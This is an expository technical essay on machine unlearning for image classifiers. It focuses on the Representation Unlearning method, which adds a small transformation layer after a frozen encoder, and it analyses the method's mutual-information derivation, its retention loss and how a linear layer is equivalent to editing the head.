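# Unlearning in Representation Space with an Information Bottleneck

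## What unlearning asks for, and how information is measured

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. The usual reason for doing this is legal, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. Deleting a record from a dataset is easy, but removing its trace from every model that learned from the dataset can take a great deal of work, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out. Neural networks often memorise parts of their training data.

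It is less settled how far the law applies to the model itself. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an article from IAPP, a trade body for privacy professionals, argues that an individual request does not oblige a company to retrain, but acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this. EDPB (2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, treats erasure from AI systems as a right that needs technical means, and describes the available techniques as early-stage academic research.

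Engineers may also want a model to unlearn training examples that turn out to be mislabeled or poisoned. Poisoned examples are ones an attacker planted to make the model misbehave.

### The retrained model as the standard

The surest way to remove the influence of unwanted training data is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch without that data. The unwanted examples are called the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data is the *retain set*. The new model, trained only on the retain set, is called the *retrained model* and is the usual standard of comparison.

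Training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so retraining defines a probability distribution over models. Cao and Yang count a removal as successful only if the resulting model has the same distribution as a retrained one, and *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) starts from their definition. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, classifies full retraining as exact unlearning and calls anything that only comes close "approximate unlearning". A formal version of closeness, (ε, δ)-unlearning, requires that for every set of possible models, the probability that one procedure produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus δ. When ε and δ are both zero, this is Cao and Yang's condition.

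Retraining a large network takes about as much computation as training it the first time, and a company that receives a deletion request every week cannot retrain for each one. Most researchers therefore look for a procedure that needs much less computation and produces a model close to the retrained one.

That standard has two known weaknesses. It does not guarantee privacy, because it specifies which model unlearning should produce but does not limit what that model reveals. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* cites a task that does not harm privacy when nobody deletes anything, but in which a few deletions let an adversary reconstruct almost all of the remaining data. The standard also fails when engineers have found only some of the bad data. If an attacker planted 1,000 images and the engineers find 700, a model retrained without those 700 still learns from the other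 300. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods degrade rapidly once the share found drops below 80 per cent.

Suppose an image classifier was trained on 50,000 photographs, 5,000 from each of ten classes, one of which is ships. In *class forgetting*, the forget set is all 5,000 ship photographs. In *random forgetting*, it is a random sample from the whole collection, say 5,000 photographs with about 500 from each class. The names vary between papers. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses "class-wise" and "random-subset" forgetting, and *Erase at the Core* (2026) uses "sample-wise" for removing individual examples.

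The two forget sets are the same size here, but the tasks require different behaviour. After class forgetting, the retrained model knows nine classes and should never answer "ship". It still has to assign each ship to one of those nine, probably aeroplane or lorry, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) observes that earlier work largely overlooked this behaviour. An unlearned model that never answers "ship" could still be easy to tell from a retrained one if it assigns the ships differently. After random forgetting, the retrained model has about 4,500 other ships to learn from, so it will generalise and classify many of the forgotten ones correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes this point about retrained models in general. Near-zero accuracy on the forget set, which is desirable after class forgetting, is therefore a sign of damage after random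 forgetting.

Random forgetting therefore needs a different test. A common choice is *membership inference*, which means guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that this works because models often behave differently on their training data, for instance by giving more confident predictions. They built "shadow models" that imitate the target but have known training sets, and used them to train an attack model to tell members from non-members. The attack reached a median accuracy of 94 per cent against models trained by Google's service on 10,000 retail records, and 74 per cent against those trained by Amazon's.

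An unlearning study typically runs one attack on both the unlearned and the retrained model and reports the gap. Findings differ on how much the choice of attack matters. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that it can change which unlearning method performs best. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cites earlier experiments to argue that different attacks generally lead to the same conclusion, and justifies using low-compute attacks without shadow models on that basis. A small gap under a single low-compute attack is therefore fairly weak evidence that unlearning worked.

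### Changing the weights or changing the features

An image classifier has two parts. The *encoder*, which is nearly the whole network, turns a photograph x into a list of numbers z, called its *representation* or feature vector. The *head* turns z into ten class scores with one linear step, Wz + b, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the encoder has about 11 million weights and z has 512 entries.

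Most unlearning methods are designed to map the trained weights θ to new weights θ′ close to those of the retrained model. The alternative is to leave θ unchanged and map the features it produces, z, to a new vector z′. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, do this by adding a small trained layer after the encoder. They argue that a function on a few hundred numbers is much easier to learn than a function on millions.

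They describe the target as z′ ≈ z_r, where z_r is the feature vector the retrained model would produce. This is best read loosely, because two networks that start from different random weights seldom use the same coordinate for the same thing. A literal match would therefore mean little even between two retrained models. The features also have to remain usable by the original head, which was trained on the original z.

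### Measuring information

To say that features "contain information" about some data, one needs a measure. The basic tool is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log₂( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over all outcomes a, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. The divergence is infinite if some outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

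Take a single feature that is either on or off, and a label that is either "ship" or "other". To keep the arithmetic simple, let half the photographs in a test sample show ships. The feature is on for 80 per cent of the ships and 20 per cent of the rest, which gives these joint probabilities:

| | Feature on | Feature off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
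| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The feature's distribution is (0.8, 0.2) among ships and (0.5, 0.5) over the whole sample. The KL divergence of the first from the second is 0.8 · log₂(1.6) + 0.2 · log₂(0.4), or about 0.278 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.322 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

*Mutual information* is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

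I(A;B) = D( P(A,B) ‖ P(A)·P(B) )

If feature and label were independent, every inner cell of the table would be 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.8 · log₂(0.40/0.25) + 0.2 · log₂(0.10/0.25), or about 0.278 bits. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information also equals the divergence between the feature's distribution for a given label and its overall distribution, averaged over the labels. Here the divergence is about 0.278 bits for both labels.

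Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, starts from a third form, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable measured in bits. Without the feature, the label is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the feature reduces this to 0.722 bits. Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, implies that with 0.722 bits left, no rule based only on this feature can have an error rate below 20 per cent. Answering "ship" whenever the feature is on reaches that limit. If the mutual information were zero, the best rule would be no better than a coin toss.

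Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), measures how much information A and B share once C is known, averaged over the values of C. It can be larger than the unconditional mutual information, I(A;B). For example, two independent fair coin tosses share no information, but once we know whether they match, each toss determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit.

One theorem about these quantities matters especially for a layer that sits on top of an encoder. Write X → Z → Z′ for a chain in which Z′ depends on X only through Z. Here X is the photograph, Z its representation, and Z′ whatever a later step computes from Z. The *data-processing inequality* states that

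I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z)

The proof is short when Z′ is a function of Z. Knowing Z then means knowing Z′, so the uncertainty about X given Z equals the uncertainty given both, and discarding Z cannot lower it. The same holds for the label in place of the photograph. If a later step randomly flips the on/off feature one time in ten, the feature's mutual information with the label falls from 0.278 to about 0.173 bits, and no subsequent step can restore the difference.

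A later step can satisfy the inequality without removing any information, even if accuracy collapses. Suppose the step always swaps "on" and "off". A head that maps "on" to "ship" will now be wrong four times out of five, but the mutual information is still 0.278 bits, and a new head could predict the label as accurately as before.

### From the classic bottleneck to two sets of data

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used mutual information to define a good summary. A recording of speech holds far more than the words spoken. If the words are what matters, the summary should keep what bears on them and drop the rest. For an input X, a summary Z and a target Y, they choose the summary that minimises

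I(Z;X) − β · I(Z;Y)

The first term measures how much detail about the input the summary carries, which should be small, and the second measures how much information it carries about the target, which should be large. The weight β sets the trade-off between them. At β = 0, the best summary maps every input to the same point, and as β grows without limit, the summary becomes arbitrarily detailed.

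Both terms are hard to compute for images and large networks. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced each term with a *variational bound*, a computable limit found by substituting a chosen distribution for an unknown one in the formula. They also made the encoder's output random in a way that lets gradients pass through the sampled value, so the network can be trained with ordinary gradient methods.

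Alemi and colleagues multiply the other term, I(Z;X), by β, so in their version a large β means strong compression. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once β passed roughly 0.01. At that point the summary carried less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the image, which is too little to distinguish ten classes.

The classic bottleneck selects which details to keep within each input. For a ship photograph, it might keep the outline of the hull and drop the colour of the sky. *Unlearning Information Bottleneck* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to unlearning by replacing Z with the model's weights, but it still balances information about the remaining data's inputs against information about their labels. Almudévar and Ortega instead want Z′ to keep everything Z held about the retain set and hold nothing about the forget set, and they define neither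 aim using labels. If cats are retained and ships forgotten, Z′ should keep every detail Z held of a cat and lose both the hull and the sky of a ship.

Both kinds of photograph pass through the same function, which receives z without a tag showing which set it came from. The severity of the conflict must then depend on where the two sets lie in feature space. Ships are a separate class, so they mostly occupy their own region. But 500 randomly chosen cats lie among 4,500 others, and a function that blurs the 500 can hardly leave the rest unchanged.

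Removing all information about the forget set is also a different goal from matching the retrained model. A network that has never trained on ships will still produce different features for photographs of a tanker and a dinghy, so the mutual information between its representation and the ship photographs is well above zero.

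## A small layer added after the encoder

Almudévar and Ortega presented Representation Unlearning at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The method adds a small trained layer, the *transformation layer* f, between the encoder and the head.

### The path of one photograph

The last group of convolutional layers in ResNet-18 outputs 512 small grids of numbers, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* shows. The network averages each grid into a single number and passes the resulting vector z to the head.

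The transformation layer doesn't change how z is computed. It turns z into a vector z′, also with 512 entries, and the original head computes Wz′ + b instead of Wz + b. For a photograph of a cat, a retained class, z′ should be almost equal to z so that the scores stay as they were. For a photograph of a ship, z′ should differ enough from z that "ship" no longer gets the highest score.

Training can start with f as the identity, so the network initially behaves exactly like the original. Each step draws one batch from the forget set, one from the retain set, and a reference batch from the two sets combined. All three go through the frozen encoder. The training loss combines a retention term, which keeps the features of the retain set in place, with a forgetting term, which moves the features of the forget set. Both terms compare only feature vectors, so training f uses no labels or class scores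 when retained data are available.

### Reasons for working on the features

Almudévar and Ortega's main argument is about size. They tested on three standard sets of small labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), using a different network for each. The table below lists the number of trainable parameters in each part. The totals for the two ResNets come from PyTorch, and the total for the third network comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (2016).

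| Dataset | Network | Features | Encoder | Head | Linear f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 512 | about 11.2 million | 5,130 | 262,656 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 640 | about 36.5 million | 64,100 | 410,240 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 512 | about 21.3 million | 102,600 | 262,656 |

A linear f has between 1 and 2.5 per cent as many parameters as the encoder, so the saving comes from freezing the encoder. In every row, f has more parameters than the head, so a method that trained only the head would train even fewer.

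Their other argument is that classes are nearly linearly separable in late layers, meaning that a linear classifier can tell them apart. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trained such classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers and found that separability rose steadily with depth. Almudévar and Ortega therefore place f just before the head, where the geometry is simplest, and keep f simple.

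### Linear, or with a hidden layer

When retained data are available, they use a linear f. In the zero-shot setting, where unlearning has only the trained model and the forget set, they use a small network with one hidden layer. They chose by comparing how closely the final class probabilities matched those of the retrained model with zero, one and two hidden layers. Depth made little difference with retained data, but one hidden layer worked best in the zero-shot setting. They suspect that a linear map is too limited to reshape the features there, and that two hidden layers overfit because the forget set gives too little guidance.

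Separability does not guarantee that a linear f can remove one class and leave the others in place. Suppose a network has a single feature z, with cats at −1, ships at 0 and dogs at 1, and a head that gives "cat" the score −z, "ship" a constant 0.5 and "dog" the score z. This head classifies all three correctly. A linear f has the form az + c, and the only one that leaves both cats and dogs in place is the identity, which leaves ships in place too. The function 2z + 0.6 removes the answer "ship" by sending ships to 0.6, where "dog" has the highest score, but it also moves cats to −1.4 and dogs to 2.6.

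One hidden unit is enough to avoid this. The function 1 − 2·max(0, −z) leaves cats at −1 and dogs at 1 but moves ships from 0 to 1, so the head classifies them as dogs.

With 512 features, a linear f can much more easily move the ships without moving the other classes. It could do so exactly if each of the ten classes were a single point and the ship point lay outside the flat space through the other nine. Real features scatter around such points in many directions, so a linear f that moves the ships also has to move retained photographs to the extent that they vary along the same directions as the ships.

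Almudévar and Ortega illustrate their method with an artificial dataset of six classes and a network with only two features. With retained data, the forgotten class merges into its neighbours while the other five clusters hardly move. A linear map of the plane could do this only if the five clusters lay on one line, because a linear map that fixes three points not on a line is the identity. So f was presumably nonlinear in this demonstration, unlike in their main experiments with retained data.

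### A linear layer amounts to a changed head

The linear version has a further property, which follows from a line of algebra that the reader can check; it is not a published criticism of the method. A linear f computes z′ = Az + c, where A is a 512 × 512 matrix and c is a vector with 512 entries. Putting this into the head gives

W(Az + c) + b = (WA)z + (Wc + b)

For ten classes, WA has 10 rows and 512 columns, like W, and Wc + b has ten entries, like b. A head with weights WA and bias Wc + b, attached directly to the original features, therefore gives every photograph the same class scores as the added layer followed by the original head. In the one-feature example, f(z) = 2z + 0.6 changes the three scores to −2z − 0.6, 0.5 and 2z + 0.6. Editing the head and leaving out f would give the same scores.

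Conversely, if the rows of W are linearly independent, some A and c will produce any given new head. This condition can hold in all three networks because each has more features than classes. Training a linear f and training the head alone then search the same set of classifiers, so any predictions obtainable by changing the features this way can also be obtained by changing the head's weights. The two can still end at different classifiers, because the loss determines which one training picks.

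On CIFAR-10, the search uses about 262,000 numbers to set about 5,000. The surplus of about 257,000 corresponds to changes in z′ that leave every class score the same. These changes still affect training because the loss compares all 512 features, not just the scores. They would also matter to a customer who receives z′ itself, such as one who buys feature vectors for image search.

A company that releases only class scores can fold f into the head by computing WA and Wc + b once, storing them as the head's new weights and bias, and deleting f. Predictions then take no longer than before. If another deletion request arrives, the company can train a new linear f and fold that in too. A company that releases feature vectors must keep f as a separate step, because folding it into the head would expose the original z.

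Folding a trained linear update into existing weights is common with language models. *LoRA* (2021) trains a small linear update to a frozen weight matrix and adds it to the matrix before deployment, so the adapted model runs no slower than one fine-tuned in the usual way. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this with bottleneck adapters, which are small inserted layers that contain a nonlinear step and do not merge in the same way.

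*Machine Unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020) also provides a precedent in unlearning, removing a class by applying a linear filter to the class scores. The authors estimated the average scores for each class, then built a matrix that drops the forgotten class's score from the retained classes' averages, leaves those averages otherwise unchanged, and maps the forgotten class's average to a chosen target. Multiplying this matrix into W gives a new head, and the old W can then be discarded. Their preferred target keeps the forgotten class's relative scores for the other classes but shifts their overall level. When they removed aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 models, the average predictions for aeroplanes matched those of retrained models well.

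Baumhauer and colleagues aim for *weak unlearning*, which requires the distribution of the model's outputs to match that of a retrained model. The stronger form requires the distribution of the model itself to match. Representation Unlearning can reach at most the weak form, because it keeps the encoder that learned from the forget set.

Changing only the head can be enough to score well on the usual measures of class forgetting. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran several unlearning methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the head alone. In one test they removed a CIFAR-10 class by further training on the retain set. Updating the whole network left 47.67 per cent accuracy on the forgotten class, while updating only the head brought it to zero. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 94.26 per cent with the full update and 93.20 per cent with the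 head-only update. Head-only updates did about as well as full updates in most of their other comparisons, even though the features underneath stayed the same. With a projection-based method and three forgotten classes, however, the head-only update left 68.45 per cent accuracy on those classes, against 57.43 per cent for the full update.

A new head can therefore often bring accuracy on a forgotten class close to zero, so a good result from a linear f does not show that working in feature space was necessary. A fair test would compare f with a head trained alone for a similar time. None of the competing methods that Almudévar and Ortega describe trains only the head.

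Random forgetting is harder for the linear version because the forgotten and retained photographs lie close together in feature space. The new head is still a linear function of z, so it gives nearby photographs nearly the same scores.

A hidden layer breaks the equivalence. Such an f computes A₂σ(A₁z + c₁) + c₂, where σ is a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative entries with zero. After the head, this becomes

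(WA₂)σ(A₁z + c₁) + (Wc₂ + b)

The head can absorb A₂ and c₂, but A₁, c₁ and σ have to stay separate. The scores are no longer a linear function of z, so in general no edit of the original head can reproduce them. The zero-shot version therefore adds a layer that has to run on every input.

### Time, memory and delay

Both versions need far less computation than retraining. The speed-ups below are for removing 10 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet. Peak memory is the most GPU memory in use at any moment during unlearning.

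| | f with retained data | f without retained data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up, Tiny ImageNet | 233 times | 757 times | 1 |
| Peak memory, CIFAR-10 | 661 MB | 610 MB | 1,407 MB |
| Peak memory, Tiny ImageNet | 1,986 MB | 1,971 MB | 8,318 MB |

The zero-shot version is faster because it processes only the forget set. A rough calculation makes both speed-ups plausible. Almudévar and Ortega retrained the Tiny ImageNet network for 160 passes over the data. A training pass typically takes about three times as much computation as running the network, so retraining takes about as much as 480 runs over the retain set. A 233-fold speed-up reduces that to about two runs. The zero-shot version's 757-fold speed-up reduces it to processing about 60,000 photographs, or twelve runs over the 5,000 in the forget set. The speed-ups also depend on how long the comparison model trains. If 80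 passes were enough for retraining, both figures would halve.

Even this computation is partly avoidable. The algorithm sends each batch through the encoder again at every step, although a frozen encoder returns the same z for the same input. Storing 512 features for each of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training photographs would take only about 200 MB. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) store the features in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*. Their method also inserts a trained linear map before an unchanged head, and on Tiny ImageNet it adjusts 192,000 parameters in a network of 27.7 million. The optimisation took 0.24 seconds, compared with 858 seconds for retraining, but the 0.24 seconds excludes the initial run that computes the features.

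The memory saving has a similar cause. Training a whole network requires storing every layer's intermediate results until the gradients are computed, whereas a frozen encoder's can be discarded immediately. Retraining uses about twice as much memory as the added layer on CIFAR-10 and about four times as much on Tiny ImageNet. Of the other unlearning methods that Almudévar and Ortega tested on Tiny ImageNet, UNSIR had the lowest peak, at 4,282 MB. It damages the weights tied to the forgotten class and then repairs the network. On CIFAR-100, their two versions needed about 1,365 MB each, while GKT, a competing zero-shot method, needed 10,048 MB.

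The extra layer slightly slows every later prediction. Almudévar and Ortega measured an added delay of 0.59 microseconds per input on CIFAR-10 and 1.09 on Tiny ImageNet. Both networks produce 512 features, so the difference may come more from the measurement conditions than from f. Almudévar and Ortega estimate that a model would have to process billions of inputs before the accumulated delay exceeded the time for retraining. This is consistent with the delay measured on Tiny ImageNet, which would add up to one hour after about 3.3 billion inputs.

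The paper lists this delay as a permanent drawback of its method and suggests that future work could avoid it by training the encoder itself with the same loss, which would take much more computation. For class scores, folding f into the head already removes the delay in the linear version, so it remains only in the version with a hidden layer.

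## The term that preserves retained data

The retention term has to stop f from disturbing the features of retained photographs. Almudévar and Ortega derive a loss by bounding the quantity in a condition on mutual information. The loss is the squared distance between each retained feature vector and its transformed version. This loss is sensible, but the condition holds for every possible f, so it cannot be the reason the loss works. An older bound on mutual information gives a better reason.

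### From the condition to a squared distance

Let X_r be a photograph drawn at random from the retain set. The condition is

I(Z′;Z|X_r) = 0

Almudévar and Ortega interpret a positive value as a sign that f has removed information relevant to X_r, so they try to make the value as small as possible. Written out, with E for an average over retained photographs and their features, it is

I(Z′;Z|X_r) = E[ ln( p(z′|z) / p(z′|x_r) ) ]

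The numerator is the distribution of the new representation given the old one. The denominator is its distribution given only the photograph, which the paper treats as too hard to compute. The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

The derivation has three steps. First, multiply and divide inside the logarithm by a distribution r(z′|x_r) that we are free to choose. Second, split the logarithm in two, which gives a difference of two average KL divergences:

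I(Z′;Z|X_r) = E[ D( p(z′|z) ‖ r(z′|x_r) ) ] − E[ D( p(z′|x_r) ‖ r(z′|x_r) ) ]

The third step is to drop the second average. It is never negative, so the first average alone is an upper bound, and this bound is the retention loss L_r. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes the same step for ordinary mutual information.

Computing the bound requires choosing the distributions p(z′|z) and r(z′|x_r). The real network produces exactly one z′ for each z, and the KL divergence of a single point from a spread-out distribution is infinite. For the derivation, Almudévar and Ortega therefore treat both distributions as Gaussian with variance 1 in every entry, although the network itself adds no noise. They centre p(z′|z) on f(z) and r(z′|x_r) on the encoder's original output z, because they want retained features to stay where they were.

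For a single entry, let P be a Gaussian centred on a and Q one centred on b, both with variance 1. At a point t, the logarithm of their ratio is ½(t − b)² − ½(t − a)². Averaged over P, (t − a)² equals 1 and (t − b)² equals 1 + (a − b)², so the divergence is ½(a − b)². Independent entries add up, which gives

D( p(z′|z) ‖ r(z′|x_r) ) = ½‖z − f(z)‖²

Equal variances are not essential. The general formula appears in an earlier paper by the same two researchers and a co-author, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. If P has variance s² and Q has variance σ² in each of d entries, the divergence is

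½[ ‖a − b‖²/σ² + d·s²/σ² − d + d·ln(σ²/s²) ]

Only the first term depends on the centres' positions, so different variances rescale the squared distance and add a constant. Neither change affects which f minimises the loss.

In training, the loss is the average of ½‖z − f(z)‖² over a batch of retained photographs. (The zero-shot version uses one prototype per class instead.) Take three photographs with two features each, and an f that halves the second feature:

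| z | f(z) | Squared distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 4) | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.875 nats. The third photograph moved four times as far as the first but contributes sixteen times as much, so the loss most heavily penalizes the features that f moves furthest. The paper's pseudocode omits the ½ from both the retention and forgetting terms, which doubles the total loss but doesn't change the terms' relative weights.

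### Why the condition always holds

What follows is a short calculation from the paper's own definitions and does not come from a published critique.

Almudévar and Ortega define the encoder as deterministic, so a given photograph always produces the same z. If we know X_r, we also know Z, and Z′ has no uncertainty left to reduce. I(Z′;Z|X_r) is therefore zero whatever f does. The condition holds even if f sends every feature vector to the zero vector, in which case the network gives every photograph the same class scores.

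The derivation leads to the same conclusion. Because z is a function of x_r, the distributions p(z′|x_r) and p(z′|z) are identical, both being Gaussians centred on f(z). The divergence dropped in the third step therefore equals the one that was kept, and the entire loss is the gap between the bound and the mutual information. In the example with three photographs, each divergence is 0.875 nats, so the mutual information is 0.875 − 0.875 = 0.

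What the quantity does measure follows from an identity that Fischer (2020) uses, in other variables, in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*:

I(Z′;Z) = I(Z′;X_r) + I(Z′;Z|X_r)

Since Z′ depends on the photograph only through Z, the left side is all the information Z′ carries about Z and the photograph together. The right side splits this into the information Z′ carries about the photograph and any further information it carries about Z. With a deterministic encoder, the second part is zero, so I(Z′;X_r) = I(Z′;Z). *Variational Information Maximization in Gaussian Channels* (Agakov and Barber, 2004) states the corresponding result as a proposition: if a variable passes through a deterministic function and then through noise that can produce any output, the output carries as much information about the original variable as about the function's value.

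The second part could be positive only if the encoder added its own randomness, and then the condition would be harmful. Suppose the encoder added noise of variance 1 to a single feature, and f multiplied the result by a and added unit noise, as before. Then I(Z′;Z|X_r) would be ½·log₂(1 + a²) bits, which is 0.5 bits if f leaves the feature alone (a = 1) and 0.16 bits if f halves it. The condition would hold only at a = 0, which erases the feature.

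Other researchers minimise quantities of this form to discard information. Fischer does so to compress a representation. In *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) call the corresponding quantity "superfluous information", meaning information a representation holds about its input that does not help to predict the target.

Almudévar and colleagues also used it for removal in their 2025 paper. They worked on concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable attributes, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and then base their final answer on the features behind those predictions. They wanted each feature to hold information only about its own attribute. The derivation is nearly the same and also ends in a squared distance, but the target is +3 for every photograph with the attribute and −3 for every photograph without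 it. Minimising the distance therefore reduces the differences in that feature among photographs that share the attribute.

In Representation Unlearning, the target is each photograph's own feature vector, so minimising the distance keeps the photographs' features distinct. The difference comes entirely from the choice of r. The upper bound is valid for any r, including a Gaussian centred on zero for every photograph, which would give the loss ½‖f(z)‖². This loss is smallest when f maps all the retained features to zero, yet the derivation from the condition would justify it just as well as the paper's loss.

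### Measuring what f loses

The information about retained photographs that f destroys is the amount in Z minus the amount in Z′. It can also be written as a single conditional term:

I(Z;X_r) − I(Z′;X_r) = I(Z;X_r|Z′)

Together, Z and Z′ provide I(Z;X_r) of information about the photograph, because Z′ adds nothing to Z. This total is also the information from Z′, I(Z′;X_r), plus whatever Z adds to it, I(Z;X_r|Z′). Therefore, I(Z;X_r) = I(Z′;X_r) + I(Z;X_r|Z′).

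Z′ therefore loses nothing about the retained photograph exactly when I(Z;X_r|Z′) = 0. This condition has the same three variables as the paper's, but it conditions on Z′ instead of X_r. Federici and colleagues use this form to define a *sufficient* representation, one that keeps all the information its input has about a target. Here the input is Z, the target is the retained photograph X_r, and the representation is Z′.

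In the running example with ten classes, removing the 5,000 ships leaves 45,000 photographs. If all their feature vectors differ, Z identifies the photograph exactly, and I(Z;X_r) is log₂ 45,000, or about 15.5 bits. Replacing every feature vector with the zero vector loses all of this information. Replacing each one with the average of its class keeps log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, enough to identify the class, and loses the other 12.3. Accuracy could stay the same after that second change, so preserving all the information in Z is a much stronger requirement than preserving accuracy.

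In another respect, the corrected condition is weaker than the squared distance, because it allows any reversible change, such as swapping "on" and "off" or shuffling the 512 entries. Such a change keeps all the information but can still ruin the old head's predictions. The squared distance rules it out, so it suits the method better than the corrected condition alone.

### A lower bound that justifies the loss

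Preserving information requires a lower bound on I(Z;Z′) that training can increase. Barber and Agakov derived one for noisy communication channels in *The IM Algorithm*. The derivation starts from I(Z;Z′) = H(Z) − H(Z|Z′). H(Z) does not depend on f. H(Z|Z′) is the uncertainty about the original features after seeing the new ones, and computing it requires the true distribution p(z|z′), which is usually intractable.

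Barber and Agakov replace it with a decoder q(z|z′), any distribution that guesses the original from the new version. On average, a wrong distribution assigns lower log-probability to the truth than the right one, and the shortfall is a KL divergence. Hence

I(Z;Z′) ≥ H(Z) + E[ ln q(z|z′) ]

with equality when q is the true distribution. Now choose a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on z′ itself. This decoder guesses that f has left the features where they were. Its log-probability is −½‖z − z′‖² minus a constant. The pretended noise in z′ adds d to the average squared distance, where d is the number of features, so

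I(Z;Z′) ≥ H(Z) − (d/2)·ln(2πe) − L_r

The first two terms do not depend on f, and the third is the paper's retention loss. By Agakov and Barber's proposition, the left side equals I(Z′;X_r), the information Z′ contains about the retained photographs. Reducing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the information the method is meant to keep. The loss works as intended, although the paper's condition does not explain why.

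This is also a standard use of the bound. Barber and Agakov showed that with a fixed-variance Gaussian decoder, the bound becomes the training objective of an autoencoder, a network trained to encode its input and then reconstruct it with the smallest mean squared error. Poole and colleagues describe the decoder term as a negative reconstruction error. The retention loss is the special case in which the reconstruction is z′ itself.

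A single feature shows how closely the bound follows the true value. Let z have a Gaussian distribution over the retained photographs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, and let f multiply it by a. All quantities are in bits:

| a | Retention loss | Lower bound | True I(Z′;X_r) | I(Z′;Z\|X_r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.88 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | −0.89 | 1.16 | 0 |
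| 0 | 11.54 | −9.54 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.54 | −9.54 | 3.01 | 0 |

Near a = 1, the bound is within a few hundredths of a bit of the true value, but further away it becomes useless as an estimate. Erasing the feature incurs the same loss as doubling it, although erasing destroys all the information and doubling increases it. Doubling adds information because a larger signal is easier to distinguish from fixed noise. The last column, which shows the quantity in the paper's condition, is zero in every row.

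A decoder that could learn to halve z′ would compensate for doubling it. But Agakov and Barber found that when the decoder can adapt and the channel is noisy, the encoder's weights grow without limit unless they are constrained. In unlearning, this growth would move the features away from those the old head was trained on. Fixing the decoder prevents this but loosens the bound.

With 512 features, the constant H(Z) − (d/2)·ln(2πe) is probably unknown. Poole and colleagues note that the entropy in this bound is often unknown, but that the bound can still be used to compare how much information different variables provide. If most features vary by much less than one unit, the constant is negative, and the bound guarantees nothing even when f is the identity. Assuming a smaller noise variance fixes this and only multiplies the squared distance by a constant. However, if some features are exact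 functions of others, H(Z) is minus infinity and the bound guarantees nothing at any variance. The bound is therefore a reason to prefer a smaller loss, but the value of the loss should not be read as the number of bits retained.

The change that minimises squared distance is also not always the one that preserves the most information. Barber and Agakov illustrate this by projecting a cloud of points onto a line. Principal component analysis minimises squared error by keeping the direction of greatest spread, which here is vertical, but this leaves much uncertainty about which point was projected. Projecting onto the horizontal line keeps less of the spread but identifies every point. Similarly, if f must disturb the retained features somewhat to move the ships, the retention loss favours disturbing directions in which the features vary little, even if those directions distinguish one photograph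 from another.

A small retention loss also gives a more direct guarantee about predictions, without information theory. Suppose "cat" scores 3 points higher than "dog" on a photograph of a cat, and the head's weight vectors for the two classes differ by a vector of length 2. Moving z changes the difference in scores by at most twice the distance moved, so "cat" stays ahead of "dog" if z moves less than 1.5. If the retention loss is 0.01 nats, the mean squared distance moved is 0.02, so z can have moved 1.5 or more for at most 0.02/1.5², or about 0.9 per cent, of the retained photographs. If "cat" leads by only 0.1, a move of 0.05 could be enough to change the prediction.

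## The term that suppresses the forget set

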